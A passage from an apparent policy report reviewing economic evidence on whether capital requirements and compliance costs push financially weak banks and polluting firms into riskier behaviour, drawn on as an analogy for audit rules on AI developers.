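When a bank has almost no capital, even a small loss will close it, and any further loss falls on the deposit insurer. Risky loans may also be its best chance of rebuilding its capital. A bank with somewhat more capital is careful because it could lose part of that capital without failing, and its owners would bear the loss. With still more capital, a bank can absorb most losses, so extra risk adds little to its chance of failure, and risky loans become attractive again for their higher average return.

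In the model, well-capitalised banks take risk for the higher average return, while the weakest banks gain from leaving losses to the insurer. An earlier draft of *The Impact of Capital-Based Regulation on Bank Risk-Taking* (Calem and Rob, 1996) separates the two reasons by making risky loans return 0.3 percentage points less on average than the safe asset. In that simulation, banks with capital above 3.6 per cent kept their risky loans to the minimum allowed, 5 per cent of assets, but banks with less capital still put everything into them.

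### The effect of a small surcharge

In 1993, the American deposit insurer began to charge higher premiums to banks with low capital or poor supervisory ratings. Calem and Rob simulated this as a surcharge of 0.05 percentage points on the deposits of every undercapitalised bank. In the main version of the simulation, banks with capital between 1.0 and 2.6 per cent switched from holding few risky loans to holding only risky loans.

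| Capital | Risky share before surcharge | Risky share after surcharge | Chance of failure within a period, before | Chance of failure within a period, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | at most 15% | 100% | 0.67% | 22.91% |
| 2.6% | at most 15% | 100% | 0.90% | 19.69% |
| 6.0% | 40% | 40% | unchanged | unchanged |

The surcharge is small compared with its effect. A bank with capital of 1 and deposits of 99 pays a surcharge of about 0.05 a year. If it held only Treasury bills, it would need five years to rebuild its capital to 6, with or without the surcharge. The bank must therefore have been almost indifferent between investing safely and gambling before the surcharge was introduced.

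A weak bank that lends carefully would very probably survive, so its risk-taking is not gambling for resurrection. But a careful bank would have to go several years without paying dividends. On Calem and Rob's estimates of loan losses, a bank that holds only risky loans has roughly a one-in-three chance of returning to full capital in a single year, and if it fails, the insurer covers most of the losses.

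Calem and Rob explain the switch in two ways. The surcharge increases what the bank owes on its deposits, and so the amount it leaves the insurer to pay if it fails. It also reduces the bank's future profits, so the owners have less to lose.

The regulators had hoped that the prospect of paying more would encourage well-capitalised banks to stay that way. In the simulations it had no noticeable effect on them, because losses on the risky loans are rare but large, so holding slightly fewer of them does little to improve a bank's chance of meeting the capital requirement. In one example from Calem and Rob's 1996 draft, a well-capitalised bank that cut its risky loans from 55 to 50 per cent of assets would raise its chance of meeting the requirement the next year only from 78.8 to 79.2 per cent.

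The surcharge resembles a compliance cost more than a capital requirement does, because the bank owes it whether it makes risky loans or safe ones, and the money does not stay in the bank as capital. But a bank stops owing the surcharge once it has rebuilt its capital, whereas a developer would have to keep paying for audits after it recovered. This continuing expense would make recovery less valuable to the developer and so weaken its reason to be careful.

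### Raising the requirement from 6 to 8 per cent

Calem and Rob also simulated a higher capital requirement, using a version of their model where the risky loans promise 11.75 per cent and are somewhat more likely to default. These are the results for banks that comply at each level.

| Required capital | Share of assets in risky loans | Chance of failure within a period |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 35% | 0.98% |
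| 6.4% | 35% | 0.96% |
| 6.8% | 40% | 0.99% |
| 7.2% | 40% | 0.97% |
| 7.6% | 45% | 1.00% |
| 8.0% | 45% | 0.98% |

A bank that complies with the 8 per cent requirement has a third more capital than before, but it is just as likely to fail, because it holds more risky loans. (The paper's text gives the probability of failure as 0.098 in one place, but its table has 0.0098, which fits the other results.) The small ups and downs are probably not economically meaningful, because the simulated bank can change its risky share only in steps of five percentage points.

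The evidence on weak banks is less consistent. Calem and Rob report that the higher requirement tends to widen the range of capital over which undercapitalised banks take the most risk possible. In their 1996 draft, however, raising the requirement from 6 to 7 per cent had little effect on that range except in the version where the risky loans had a lower average return than the safe asset. In that version, the upper limit of the range rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent capital. The surcharge has a clearer effect on weak banks than the higher requirement.

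### How much depends on the inputs

All these results come from simulations. Calem and Rob calculated what a bank would do if its owners wanted only to maximise the value of their shares, and if it could choose between only two kinds of asset and could not shrink. They took many of the inputs from data, but they did not observe any bank moving from 15 to 100 per cent risky loans.

Small changes in those inputs can eliminate the gambling. In the version with no surcharge and loans that promise 11.75 per cent, banks with capital of up to 3.8 per cent take the most risk possible. If deposits cost 0.05 percentage points more, that limit rises to 4.8 per cent. If they cost 0.1 points less, no bank takes the most risk possible, and the weakest take the least. A wider margin between what a bank earns and what it pays depositors makes it more profitable, so its owners have more to lose.

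The U-shape also depends on the promised return on the risky loans. If that return is 11.45 per cent or less, banks take the minimum risk at every level of capital, and if it is 12.25 per cent or more, they take the maximum. Calem and Rob reasonably argue that neither situation could last, because if every bank wanted only safe assets, the interest rate on risky loans would rise until some banks wanted to make them. But the U-shape still appears only within a range of less than one percentage point in this version, and a real bank's owners and managers may not judge their prospects that precisely.

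In all four versions of the simulation in the 1996 draft, a surcharge of 0.1 percentage points widened the range of capital over which banks took the most risk possible. The size of the effect varied. The upper limit of the range rose from 0.8 to 3.0 per cent in one version, while it reached only 0.4 per cent in another, where no bank had gambled without the surcharge. The simulations therefore support the claim that an extra cost can make a weak bank gamble, but they don't reliably show how many would.

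### When owners can pay in new capital

In the simulations described so far, an undercapitalised bank can rebuild its capital only from profits. Calem and Rob also tried a version in which the owners can use their own money to restore the bank's capital to the required level at the end of a year, if the bank is still solvent.

The option to pay in new capital later made almost no difference to how much risk banks took, because owners could gamble first and pay in the capital only if the bank survived.

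The surcharge made being undercapitalised more expensive, so the owners of more banks chose to pay in new capital. If such a bank survived the year, it returned to full capital and became less likely to fail. This could offset part of the extra risk that the surcharge causes if weak banks have ready access to outside capital, though Calem and Rob call this "a big 'if'". A higher capital requirement, by contrast, generally made owners less willing to rescue an undercapitalised bank.

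### When a requirement makes a weak firm riskier

Together with the one-period models, these results suggest when a requirement is likely to increase risk.

A bank switches to gambling only if its owners' stake is close to the level at which gambling becomes worthwhile for them, as in the earlier example of the developer. In the main surcharge simulation, only banks with between 1.0 and 6 per cent capital switched. Banks with less were already taking as much risk as they could, and those with the full 6 per cent did not react.

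The effect also depends on other people bearing much of the loss. In the example illustrating Blum's argument, the owners gambled because they would lose only the bank if it failed. If they also had to repay more than about 3.6 of their depositors' losses, they would be careful even under the 8 per cent requirement.

Blum's argument depends on new equity being expensive or unavailable, since a bank that can easily raise capital next year has no need to gamble for it this year. This assumption matters less for an undercapitalised bank whose owners can wait for the result of a gamble before deciding whether to put in more capital.

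The need to rebuild capital pushes a weak firm towards risk only if the firm owes the cost whatever it does. A charge that rises steeply enough with risk gives even a weak firm a reason to be careful. In Calem and Rob's 1996 draft, a strict enough risk-based capital requirement cut a well-capitalised bank's risky loans from 55 to 10 per cent of its assets. Milder versions increased them, because the bank preferred to raise more capital and take more risk. In the 1997 paper, only the steepest of eight risk-based requirements reduced risk, and only from 40 to 35 per cent.

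Finally, the regulator has to be either unable to see the risky conduct or unable to forbid it. In the simulation, nothing stops the bank with 1.0 per cent capital from moving all its assets into risky loans, although American law since 1991 has required supervisors to restrict banks more tightly as their capital falls. If a supervisor could limit that bank's risky loans to 15 per cent of its assets, the surcharge would still cost the owners money, but they could not respond by risking all of the bank's assets.

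## What banks did when their capital requirements rose

In the 1980s, hundreds of nearly bankrupt American thrifts took large risks with insured deposits. Economists often cite this as the standard example of gambling for resurrection. But regulators were relaxing the thrifts' capital requirements at the time, so evidence for or against tighter rules has to come from later studies of banks.

### The savings and loan crisis

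Thrifts took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money at fixed rates for up to thirty years. After interest rates rose around 1980, a thrift whose mortgages earned 8 per cent might have had to pay depositors 11 per cent. It would then lose 3 a year on every 100 of mortgages, and capital of 5 would last less than two years. By the end of 1982, hundreds of thrifts were insolvent. Their insured depositors had no reason to leave, and the insurance fund could not have repaid them all if regulators had closed every insolvent thrift.

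Many of the thrifts that stayed open grew fast and moved into commercial property and junk bonds. When these investments failed, the insurer bore most of the losses, and by the end of 1999 the crisis had cost taxpayers about $124 billion. The option models predict such risk-taking when owners have no equity left to lose. But Congress had also widened the range of assets that thrifts could buy, so even healthy thrifts would probably have made riskier loans than before.

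Federal regulators cut the minimum capital for thrifts from 5 per cent to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in 1982. They also let thrifts count items such as goodwill, which cannot absorb losses, as capital. A thrift with capital of 3.5 per cent would have broken either earlier minimum but could keep growing after 1982. Because the requirements were loosened, the thrift crisis is good evidence that weak firms gamble when someone else bears the losses, but not that tighter requirements make them gamble more. Leniency may have prolonged the gambling by keeping insolvent thrifts open.

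Congress raised thrifts' capital requirements in 1989. The same law made thrifts sell their junk bonds and created an agency to deal with insolvent institutions, so what happened afterward doesn't show how thrifts would have responded to higher requirements alone.

### Banks near the 1988 minimum

The Basel Accord of 1988, which set the first international capital standards, provides a better test. It required internationally active banks to have total capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that minimum had to be core capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. The rest could include some long-term debt that ranks behind deposits.

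Van Roy (*The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios*, 2005) studied 576 commercial banks in six countries between 1988 and 1995. He measured a bank's risk by its risk-weighted share, its risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. The example bank from the start of the report, with 80 in loans and 20 in government bonds, has a risk-weighted share of 80 per cent.

Banks choose their capital and their risk together, so it is not enough to check whether one rose after the other. Van Roy adapted a model that Shrieves and Dahl published in 1992. Each bank has a target for capital and a target for risk, and moves part of the way towards both every year:

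ΔCAP = α(CAP* − CAP₋₁) + E

ΔRISK = β(RISK* − RISK₋₁) + S

CAP is capital as a share of total assets, and RISK is risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets. Δ marks the change over the year, an asterisk marks the target, and ₋₁ marks last year's value. E and S stand for chance events. α and β are the fractions of the gap between last year's value and the target that the bank closes in a year. They were between 14 and 19 per cent in Canada, France, Italy and Britain. Nobody can observe the targets, so Van Roy estimated them from factors such as the bank's size, profits, lending and whether it was close to the minimum.

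He counted a bank as close to the minimum if its capital ratio was below the required level plus one standard deviation of its own past ratios. With a requirement of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a bank counted as close if its ratio was below 9 per cent. The table shows how much more capital rose at these banks than at other banks in the same country.

| Country | Extra rise in capital, in percentage points of assets a year |
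|---|---|
| Canada | 0.8 (total capital) |
| Britain | 0.9 (total capital, only marginally significant) |
| Japan | 0.3 (core capital) |
| United States | 0.9 (total capital), 1.5 (core capital) |
| France | no significant difference |
| Italy | no significant difference |

Banks close to the minimum did not change their risk-weighted share significantly more or less than other banks in any of the six countries. The rule seems to have raised capital in four countries without pushing weak banks towards riskier categories of assets. For the other two, Van Roy notes that some weak French banks were still state-owned and found it hard to raise equity, and that some troubled Italian banks were still losing capital.

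The exception was American banks close to the minimum that also had a credit rating or a stock-market listing. They raised their risk-weighted share by 2.7 percentage points more, and their total capital by 1.0 point more, than banks that were neither close to the minimum nor rated or listed. If such a bank started with capital of 6 and risk-weighted assets of 75 for every 100 of total assets, it would end with 7 and 77.7. Its capital ratio would rise from 8 to 9 per cent, so it would have more capital for each unit of measured risk despite holding riskier assets. Van Roy found the rise in risk only when he used total capital, not core capital.

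Across all banks, weak and strong, an extra percentage point of capital went with a fall of about 1.5 points in the risk-weighted share in the United States and a rise of about 1.6 points in Japan. There was no relationship in the other countries. The same accord applied in all of them, so local conditions probably had a large effect on how banks responded. In the United States, the accord's final stage overlapped with the 1991 law on early intervention in weak banks, and Van Roy could not separate their effects.

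Earlier studies of the accord, which Van Roy reviews, disagree about whether banks took more risk. The study most directly relevant to weak banks, by Heid and colleagues (2004), examined German savings banks between 1993 and 2000. It found that banks with little capital above the minimum raised their capital and reduced their risk at the same time, while banks well above the minimum took more risk as their capital rose.

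### What risk weights miss

These results rely on the risk-weighted share, which can miss the kind of gamble that regulators fear from a weak bank. Under the 1988 rules, a loan to a sound manufacturer and a loan to a failing property company both counted in full. If the example bank replaced 20 of the first kind with 20 of the second, its risk-weighted share would stay at 80 per cent.

Later rules let large banks estimate some of the weights themselves, so they could report lower risk without making safer loans. The weights also mainly reflect the chance that borrowers default, so a bank could have made the same bet on interest rates that ruined the thrifts without its risk-weighted share looking unusual.

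Van Roy accepts that the share may measure "regulatory risk" better than economic risk. It still has some value, since other researchers found that American banks with a high share performed worse. But weak banks may have chosen riskier assets within each category, even though Van Roy found that they did not move into riskier categories.

### Slightly undercapitalised and severely undercapitalised banks

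Most of the banks that Van Roy counted as close to the minimum still complied with it. Only 4.2 per cent of his observations were of banks below the required total capital, and only 1.0 per cent were below the required core capital. Calem and Rob's simulations suggest that banks far below the minimum are the most likely to gamble, so a study that groups them with banks just above it could miss this behaviour.

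In *Ex Ante Capital Position, Changes in the Different Components of Regulatory Capital*, Camara, Lepetit and Tarazi (2013) studied 1,451 banks in 17 European countries from 1992 to 2006, and separated moderately undercapitalised banks from strongly undercapitalised ones. Moderately undercapitalised banks had less than 8 per cent total capital but at least 4 per cent core capital, while strongly undercapitalised banks were below both thresholds. The average total capital ratio was 7.1 per cent in the moderate group and 2.5 per cent in the strong group. They then examined how a bank's risk changed when its capital changed.

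At highly capitalised banks, those above 10 per cent, a rise of 1 percentage point in capital as a share of assets was associated with a rise of about 0.8 points in the risk-weighted share. At moderately undercapitalised banks, it was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points. The undercapitalised banks also had fewer bad loans and less variable profits as their capital rose, so they seem to have been rebuilding their finances cautiously.

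Camara and colleagues conclude that strongly undercapitalised banks, by contrast, took more risk as their capital rose. They warn that this rests on only 33 banks and 44 observations. Their estimate implies that these banks' risk-weighted share rose by about 1.1 points for each point of capital, 0.3 points more than at highly capitalised banks. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups, because if there were none, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 85 per cent of the time.

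The same calculation also provides some evidence against gambling by the weakest banks. With other factors held constant, a strongly undercapitalised bank whose capital did not change reduced its risk-weighted share by 11 points more than a highly capitalised bank did. The raw averages are also inconclusive, because the risk-weighted share rose by about 5 points a year in both undercapitalised groups. The data are compatible with gambling, but also with several other patterns.

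The study offers some support for the idea that whether banks gamble depends on who bears the losses. As moderately undercapitalised banks rebuilt their capital, those that relied more on market debt became safer, while those that relied more on deposits became riskier. Market lenders had a reason to watch the bank because they could lose their money, whereas insured depositors were protected. However, the two groups together contained only 57 banks.

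These results are also difficult to apply to a new rule because Camara and colleagues observed weak banks recovering while the minimum stayed at 8 per cent. Raising capital because the regulator insists resembles a response to regulation, but a bank may instead raise it because it has had a good year, or because it is planning riskier loans and wants a larger buffer first.

### The European capital exercise of 2011

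In October 2011, during Europe's sovereign debt crisis, the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their core capital from 5 to 9 per cent of risk-weighted assets by the following June. In each country, it selected banks in order of size, largest first, until they covered at least half of the banking sector. A medium-sized bank could therefore be included in a country where most banks were small but left out in a country with larger banks, so researchers could compare similar banks with and without the new requirement.

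A bank can raise its capital ratio in three ways. The example bank, with capital of 6 and risk-weighted assets of 80, has a ratio of 7.5 per cent. To reach 9 per cent, it could raise another 1.2 from its owners, swap 13.3 of loans for government bonds, or sell 13.3 of loans and repay depositors. The authority urged banks to add capital rather than cut risk-weighted assets, but Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and Wix (2019) found that the banks met the requirement mainly by cutting risk-weighted assets.

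*Do Capital Requirements Make Banks Safer?* (Bostandzic, Irresberger et al., 2021) tested whether this apparent reduction in risk was real by comparing 29 listed banks that took part in the exercise with 56 that did not. Over nine quarters, the participants' capital ratios rose by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the others, mostly because the participants shifted towards assets with lower risk weights. Their equity grew no faster than that of the other banks in the short term.

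Bostandzic and colleagues then looked at measures that do not depend on risk weights. None clearly improved in the main comparison, and several got worse. Banks' shares lost more on their worst days and reacted more strongly to movements in the European banking sector. Both effects lasted more than a year and then faded. The gap between banks' assets and the market value of their equity also widened. Overall share price volatility did not change significantly, although it fell when the researchers compared only banks in the same country and quarter.

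These measures worsened more at participating banks that started with less capital. This is the closest result here to the claim that a requirement makes weak firms riskier, but it has two possible explanations. The new rule required more of those banks, which may have made them riskier. They were also weaker to begin with, and might have suffered more from the debt crisis even without the rule.

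Most of the measures also cannot show whether a bank chose to take more risk. One of them, market leverage, is calculated as

(total assets − book equity + market value of equity) / market value of equity.

If the example bank's shares are worth 6, the same as its book equity, its market leverage is 100/6, or 16.7. If the share price falls by 23 per cent, the shares are worth 4.6 and market leverage rises to 98.6/4.6, or 21.4. The bank looks riskier although its loans have not changed. The participants' market value fell by roughly 23 per cent relative to other banks, but that estimate was only weakly significant.

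The fall in market value accounts for most of the rise in measured risk, and lower profits may help explain that fall. Before the exercise, the participants earned about 0.50 per cent of their assets a year, and Bostandzic and colleagues found that the exercise seems to have reduced this by about 0.27 percentage points. They found no difference in dividends. They also found no sign, in one agency's (Fitch's) ratings of the likelihood of outside support, that investors had come to see government rescues as less likely. Such a change could also have lowered the banks' market value, but it would have meant that taxpayers carried less of the risk.

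This is the franchise-value effect that Hellmann and colleagues described. However, Bostandzic and colleagues roughly calculate that lower profits explain only about 30 per cent of the fall in market value. Some of the rest may come from the debt crisis. The researchers tested for this by comparing banks within the same country and by checking whether the same gap had opened when the crisis began, which it had not. These checks make the crisis a less likely explanation, but the average participant had assets of more than €600 billion and the average comparison bank only about €16 billion. Such different banks could easily have fared differently in 2011.

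The exercise therefore gives reasonable evidence that a costly rule can reduce what owners have at stake, but much weaker evidence that owners respond by taking more risk. The participating banks moved towards assets with lower risk weights, and their shares were eventually no more sensitive to the market than before. Bostandzic and colleagues suggest that the shift to safer assets may have brought that sensitivity back down.

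### A flat requirement on top of a risk-based one

After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators proposed adding a flat rule, the leverage ratio, that would require a bank to have core capital equal to perhaps 3 per cent of its assets. Critics objected that it would encourage safe banks to buy riskier assets.

Their argument applies to, for example, a bank with total assets of 100, most of them very safe, and risk-weighted assets of only 25. Under a risk-based requirement of 8 per cent, it needs capital of 2. Replacing 10 of its government bonds with ordinary loans would require another 0.8 of capital, which makes the loans less attractive. The flat rule raises its required capital to 3, whatever assets it holds. The bank can now make that swap without needing more capital, and can keep making such swaps until its risk-weighted assets reach 37.5, when the risk-based rule becomes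 the stricter one again.

Grill, Lang and Smith (2016), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, tested this on about 600 EU banks from 2005 to 2014. They compared banks below the proposed 3 per cent minimum with banks above it, before and after the announcement at the end of 2009. Banks below the minimum raised their risk-weighted share by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they would have without the rule.

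They also raised their capital. The share of banks below 3 per cent fell from about 17 per cent in 2009 to 12 per cent in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2014. Grill and colleagues used past cases of banks in distress to estimate how much each change mattered, and concluded that the extra capital far outweighed the extra risk. On a rough calculation, if the bank in the example moves 2 of its assets from government bonds into loans and raises its capital from 2 to 3, those loans would have to lose half their value to use up the extra capital.

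The flat rule was not yet binding during these years, so the study works only if banks began adjusting as soon as they heard of it. The fall in the number of banks below the line suggests that they did. Grill and colleagues also found that yearly changes in the two groups' risk-weighted shares did not differ significantly before 2010. But regulators were strengthening the risk-based rules in the same years, and the 2011 exercise affected many large banks in the sample, so the new flat rule may not explain all of the later difference.

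This study's result differs from that of the 2011 exercise, in which the risk-weighted share fell, because banks were responding to different incentives. The higher risk-based requirement gave banks more reason to hold assets with lower risk weights, since those assets required less capital. The flat rule removed that incentive for the banks it constrained.

A bank below the flat minimum could also have been healthy, with low-risk assets and comfortable profits. It might have added riskier loans simply because the rule no longer required more capital for them. This is a real drawback of flat rules, but it differs from gambling by a firm that expects to fail.

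### When capital changes for other reasons

Moreira (2024, *Risk-taking in banks*) studied a much larger group, 1,886 American bank holding companies between 1990 and 2020, and found that when a company's capital rose, its risk-weighted share rose too. Like Koehn and Santomero, he argues that banks with more capital seek higher returns in riskier assets. He takes his result as evidence against the idea that owners with more to lose are more careful. Grill and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Shrieves and Dahl's, that also found capital and risk rising together.

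The effect is small. In Moreira's simpler calculations, a 10 per cent rise in equity as a share of assets raised the risk-weighted share by about 0.3 per cent. With narrower measures of capital, which were available for only 406 companies, the rise was about 1.3 per cent. If the example bank's capital rose from 6 to 6.6, its risk-weighted assets would rise from 80 to somewhere between 80.2 and 81.1. Its capital ratio would still improve from 7.5 per cent to at least 8.1 per cent, so a bank can take more risk in this sense and still be much less likely to fail.

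To show that capital caused the change in risk, Moreira compared each bank's capital with that of its competitors. A bank with less capital than average faces pressure from investors and supervisors to raise more the next year, and he treated the resulting increase as independent of the bank's plans for risk. This method works only if having less capital than competitors does not affect risk in any other way. Moreira argues that a bank tempted to gamble looks at the regulatory minimum, not at other banks. But a bank with less capital than its competitors is often closer to the minimum, and the theory of risk-shifting predicts that owners with less capital choose different risks. The method therefore may not separate the effect of raising capital from the effect of having started with little.

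Moreira notes that he did not study capital requirements themselves. He accounted separately for banks within 1 percentage point of the minimum because earlier researchers had found that some of them gamble. His main result describes the average bank, and most American banks were well above the minimum.

*Bank capital and risk-taking*, a 2017 Bank of England working paper, studies shocks to capital using misconduct provisions, the sums a bank sets aside for fines and for compensation to customers it has mistreated. These provisions reduce the bank's capital. The approach is unusually relevant to compliance costs because the money leaves the firm, as an audit fee does, and the bank owes it regardless of which loans it makes next.

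The comparison has limits. A bank that broke the rules on selling insurance may also lend carelessly, so its culture could explain both the provision and any later risk. A fine also punishes past behaviour, so the bank may become more cautious to avoid another one. An audit rule that applies to all firms, regardless of how careful they have been, would not have this effect.

### The banks closest to failure

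These studies are missing many of the banks that would be most informative. Camara and colleagues needed at least five consecutive years of accounts for each bank. Their database listed 73 European banks as bankrupt or in liquidation, but only 11 had enough data for the sample, and only one of those appears in the sample as undercapitalised. A bank that gambled and failed within two years would probably have been excluded, while one that gambled successfully would have remained in the sample and looked healthy.

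Bostandzic and colleagues left out seven banks that went through deep restructuring or that the state took over, six of them Greek. Their results were similar when they added these banks back, along with other banks whose shares had fallen below €1. But a bank under government control may no longer be free to gamble, so including it does not show what its former owners would have done.

The evidence on banks that are slightly short of capital, or close to it, is mostly against the claim that higher requirements increase risk-taking. In Van Roy's study, banks near the minimum in four countries raised capital without generally moving into riskier categories of assets. The German savings banks and the moderately undercapitalised European banks reduced their risk as they rebuilt their capital. This is what one would expect of owners who still have something to lose and can realistically recover.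 However, risk weights are most likely to be misleading for this group, because banks near the minimum have the most to gain from making their assets look safe.

The thrifts show that gambling by banks close to insolvency can be widespread and very expensive, but they gambled while the rules were becoming looser. The best direct comparison comes from 33 European banks, and it cannot distinguish the behaviour of banks close to insolvency from that of the strongest banks. The claim that higher requirements increase risk-taking is therefore almost untested for the weakest banks, where theory makes it most plausible.

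The 2011 exercise supports one step of the argument, that a costly requirement can reduce profits and therefore the owners' stake. The market measures worsened most at banks with the least capital. No study here shows that the owners of those banks then took risks they would otherwise have refused.

In the studies that found banks took more risk, the increase was usually small, and the banks' additional capital generally more than offset it. An audit rule would not give an AI developer additional capital.

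## Safety compliance by failing firms outside banking

Rules on pollution and workplace safety resemble an audit rule more closely than capital requirements do, because a firm meets them by paying for filters, maintenance and trained staff. When precautions fail, much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as people downriver from a chemical plant.

Compliance can use a large share of a firm's resources. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) cites a survey of 97 American chemical plants in which the average plant assigned 10 per cent of its employees to managing wastewater, and the median plant 3 per cent. A firm short of cash can cut this spending at once, while any fine will come later, if it comes at all. A weak firm can therefore gamble by no longer maintaining its filters, without making the kind of risky investments the thrifts made.

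As with banks, lower compliance among financially weak firms is not evidence that a rule made them more dangerous. Suppose a plant would discharge 40 tonnes of a chemical a year without a permit. Under a permit, it discharges 10 tonnes when it is healthy and 15 when it is close to bankruptcy, so the permit still prevents 25 tonnes of discharge when the plant is weak. Tightening the permit would be counterproductive only if it led the weak plant to discharge more than 15 tonnes. Most research outside banking examines only whether distressed firms comply less, and few studies provide evidence on the effect of tightening a rule.

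### Failing from poor sales or from an accident

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) that adds franchise value to the judgment-proof model, in which owners had only the firm's assets to lose. In the newer model, a firm can fail because of poor profits or liability for an accident. Spending on care makes failure from an accident less likely but failure from poor profits more likely, because it leaves less money to cover a bad year.

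Suppose a chemical plant has net assets of 20 and future profits worth 80, so its owners have 100 at stake. It has a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would cause harm of 50 and bankrupt it. An upgrade costing 2 would cut that chance to 7 per cent, reducing expected harm by 1.5. A firm that could pay for all the harm would not buy the upgrade, and neither would owners with only 20 to lose. Owners with 100 to lose would buy it, and so take more care than is efficient.

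Suppose a better upgrade costs 1 and reduces the chance of a leak to 4 per cent, which prevents expected harm of 3. Even owners with only 20 to lose would buy it. But if the plant also has a 30 per cent chance of failing because of poor sales, and spending 1 would raise that to 35 per cent, the owners will not buy it, so they take less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

| Upgrade | What the owners could lose, and how | Average result without upgrade | Average result with upgrade | Choice |
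|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2, chance of leak falls to 7% | 20, from a leak | 18.0 | 16.7 | don't buy |
| Costs 2, chance of leak falls to 7% | 100, from a leak | 90.0 | 91.1 | buy |
| Costs 1, chance of leak falls to 4% | 20, from a leak | 18.0 | 18.2 | buy |
| Costs 1, chance of leak falls to 4% | 100, from a leak or poor sales | 63.0 | 61.8 | don't buy |

A fixed compliance cost can push a firm towards the last row, because it too leaves less money for a bad year. The effect depends on how often the firm's results are close to the point of failure. Evans and Gilpatric assume that profits cluster around a single most likely value. They accept that this may not describe a firm launching a major product, which may do very well or very badly. If the plant were going to earn 50 or lose 50, spending 1 on care would not change whether it survived, so it would have no reason to skip the better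 upgrade. With two likely outcomes, care may rise and then fall as a firm's assets increase, although poor profits still tend to discourage care more than the threat of liability does.

Evans and Gilpatric were also thinking of pollution. Trout points out that a safer product may attract more customers. Care could therefore help a firm survive if the people at risk are its own customers. For firms in distress, Evans and Gilpatric recommend minimum asset requirements over insurance, but Trout disputes this.

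There is another reason why a firm near insolvency might be too careful. According to Ohlrogge, Beard (1990) noticed that when such a firm spends money on care, most of that money may come from what its creditors would have recovered in bankruptcy. The owners get much of the benefit, because a penalty is less likely to wipe out their remaining stake. It is therefore unclear from theory whether weak firms are careless.

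### Water pollution before and after bankruptcy

Ohlrogge followed roughly 350 American firms that went bankrupt and held permits under the Clean Water Act, which limits what a facility may release into public waterways. He matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. Compliance in the two groups followed parallel trends until about four years before the bankruptcies, when the failing firms' compliance began to deteriorate.

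As bankruptcy approached, these firms became about 50 per cent more likely to exceed their limits than they had been four or more years earlier. A firm that had broken 4 of every 100 limits would now break 6. Serious violations, in which a firm released at least twice the permitted amount, rose by about 75 per cent in the last two years before bankruptcy. Firms with low-rated ("junk") debt also violated their permits more often than other firms, even if they never went bankrupt.

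After filing for bankruptcy, the firms quickly returned to their earlier level of compliance. Those that reorganised continued to comply after they left bankruptcy, so supervision by a judge is unlikely to be the main explanation. When a firm sold its facilities, the buyers tended to have far fewer violations. One buyer, Noble Americas, converted a bankrupt company's ethanol plant from coal to natural gas and installed new waste-treatment equipment.

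Badly run firms may be more likely both to go bankrupt and to pollute, but bad management alone would not explain why the same firm's pollution got worse and then better. It remains a partial explanation because many top managers lost their jobs after the bankruptcy filing, so the firms' leadership changed along with their finances.

Ohlrogge considers two main reasons why compliance worsens as firms approach bankruptcy: the owners have little left to lose from a fine, and the firm may lack the cash to maintain its equipment. Bankruptcy helps with both, since it suspends the collection of old debts, makes new loans easier to get, and often turns creditors into owners with more at stake. Compliance deteriorated most at the firms with the least capital and at those with the least cash. After firms filed for bankruptcy, compliance improved most at those that had been shortest of cash. It also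 improved more at firms that had been short of capital, but that difference was not statistically significant. Lack of cash therefore seems to be at least as important as a willingness to gamble.

The study is strong evidence that firms comply less as they approach bankruptcy. It compares firms by their distance from bankruptcy, not by the strictness of their permits, so it can't show that stricter permits would have made them pollute more. One firm in the sample, the coal company Alpha Natural Resources, did face large new requirements while it was financially weak. About a year before filing for bankruptcy, it agreed to pay $27.5 million in penalties and spend an estimated $200 million on better treatment systems. Comparing many such firms before and after similar orders would test more directly whether stricter requirements increase pollution.

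### Spills when cash runs short

A firm may cut precautions even if its owners would bear the full cost of an accident. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, describe a firm that has to divide limited money between production and preventing spills. It spends on prevention until

−P′(M) × S = 1 + C′(E).

M is spending on prevention, P is the probability of a spill, and S is what a spill costs the firm. E is the money the firm raises from outside investors, and C is the cost of raising it. The left side is what the firm saves on average by spending another dollar on prevention. The right side is the full cost of that dollar if the firm has to raise it from investors.

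For example, suppose a spill would cost a firm $10 million, and spending another $100,000 on maintenance would make a spill 1.1 percentage points less likely. The maintenance would save the firm an average of $110,000 in spill costs. The firm will pay for it if it has spare cash, but not if raising the money would cost another $20,000.

Cohn and Deryugina tested this using reports of spills in the United States. The relationship was small but consistent. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's cash flow was associated with about 2 per cent fewer spills that year and about 3 per cent fewer the next. Spills caused by operator error were more closely related to the current year's cash flow, while those caused by equipment failure were more closely related to the previous year's. One possible explanation is that overworked staff soon make mistakes, while neglected equipment takes longer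 to fail.

Because bad management could cause both low cash flow and spills, the researchers also studied two events that changed firms' finances for other reasons. A temporary tax cut let American multinationals bring home overseas profits cheaply, giving them more money to use in the United States. The financial crisis that began in late 2007 left firms that happened to have large debts falling due short of money, because they struggled to replace those loans. Compared with similar firms, the multinationals had fewer spills in the second and third years after the event, and the firms with debts falling due had more. The estimated effects were considerably larger than the ordinary relationship between cash flow and spills, but less precise.

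These events give some idea of how the cost of a rule might by itself affect a firm, because complying also takes cash out of the firm. A developer might pay for a required audit by cutting precautions that no rule requires. But an audit may also find faults, whereas neither event made firms buy any protection. Their results therefore can't show whether a rule's safety benefits would outweigh the harm done by its cost.

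Cohn and Deryugina also doubt that either event clearly changed how much owners had to lose in a bankruptcy. The events may have changed only when cash was available. In *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, a preliminary study, Bellon and Boualam (2024) look more directly for risk-shifting in American oil and gas projects completed between 2012 and 2022. They use satellite data to measure flaring (the burning of unwanted gas at a well) and official records to measure toxic releases.

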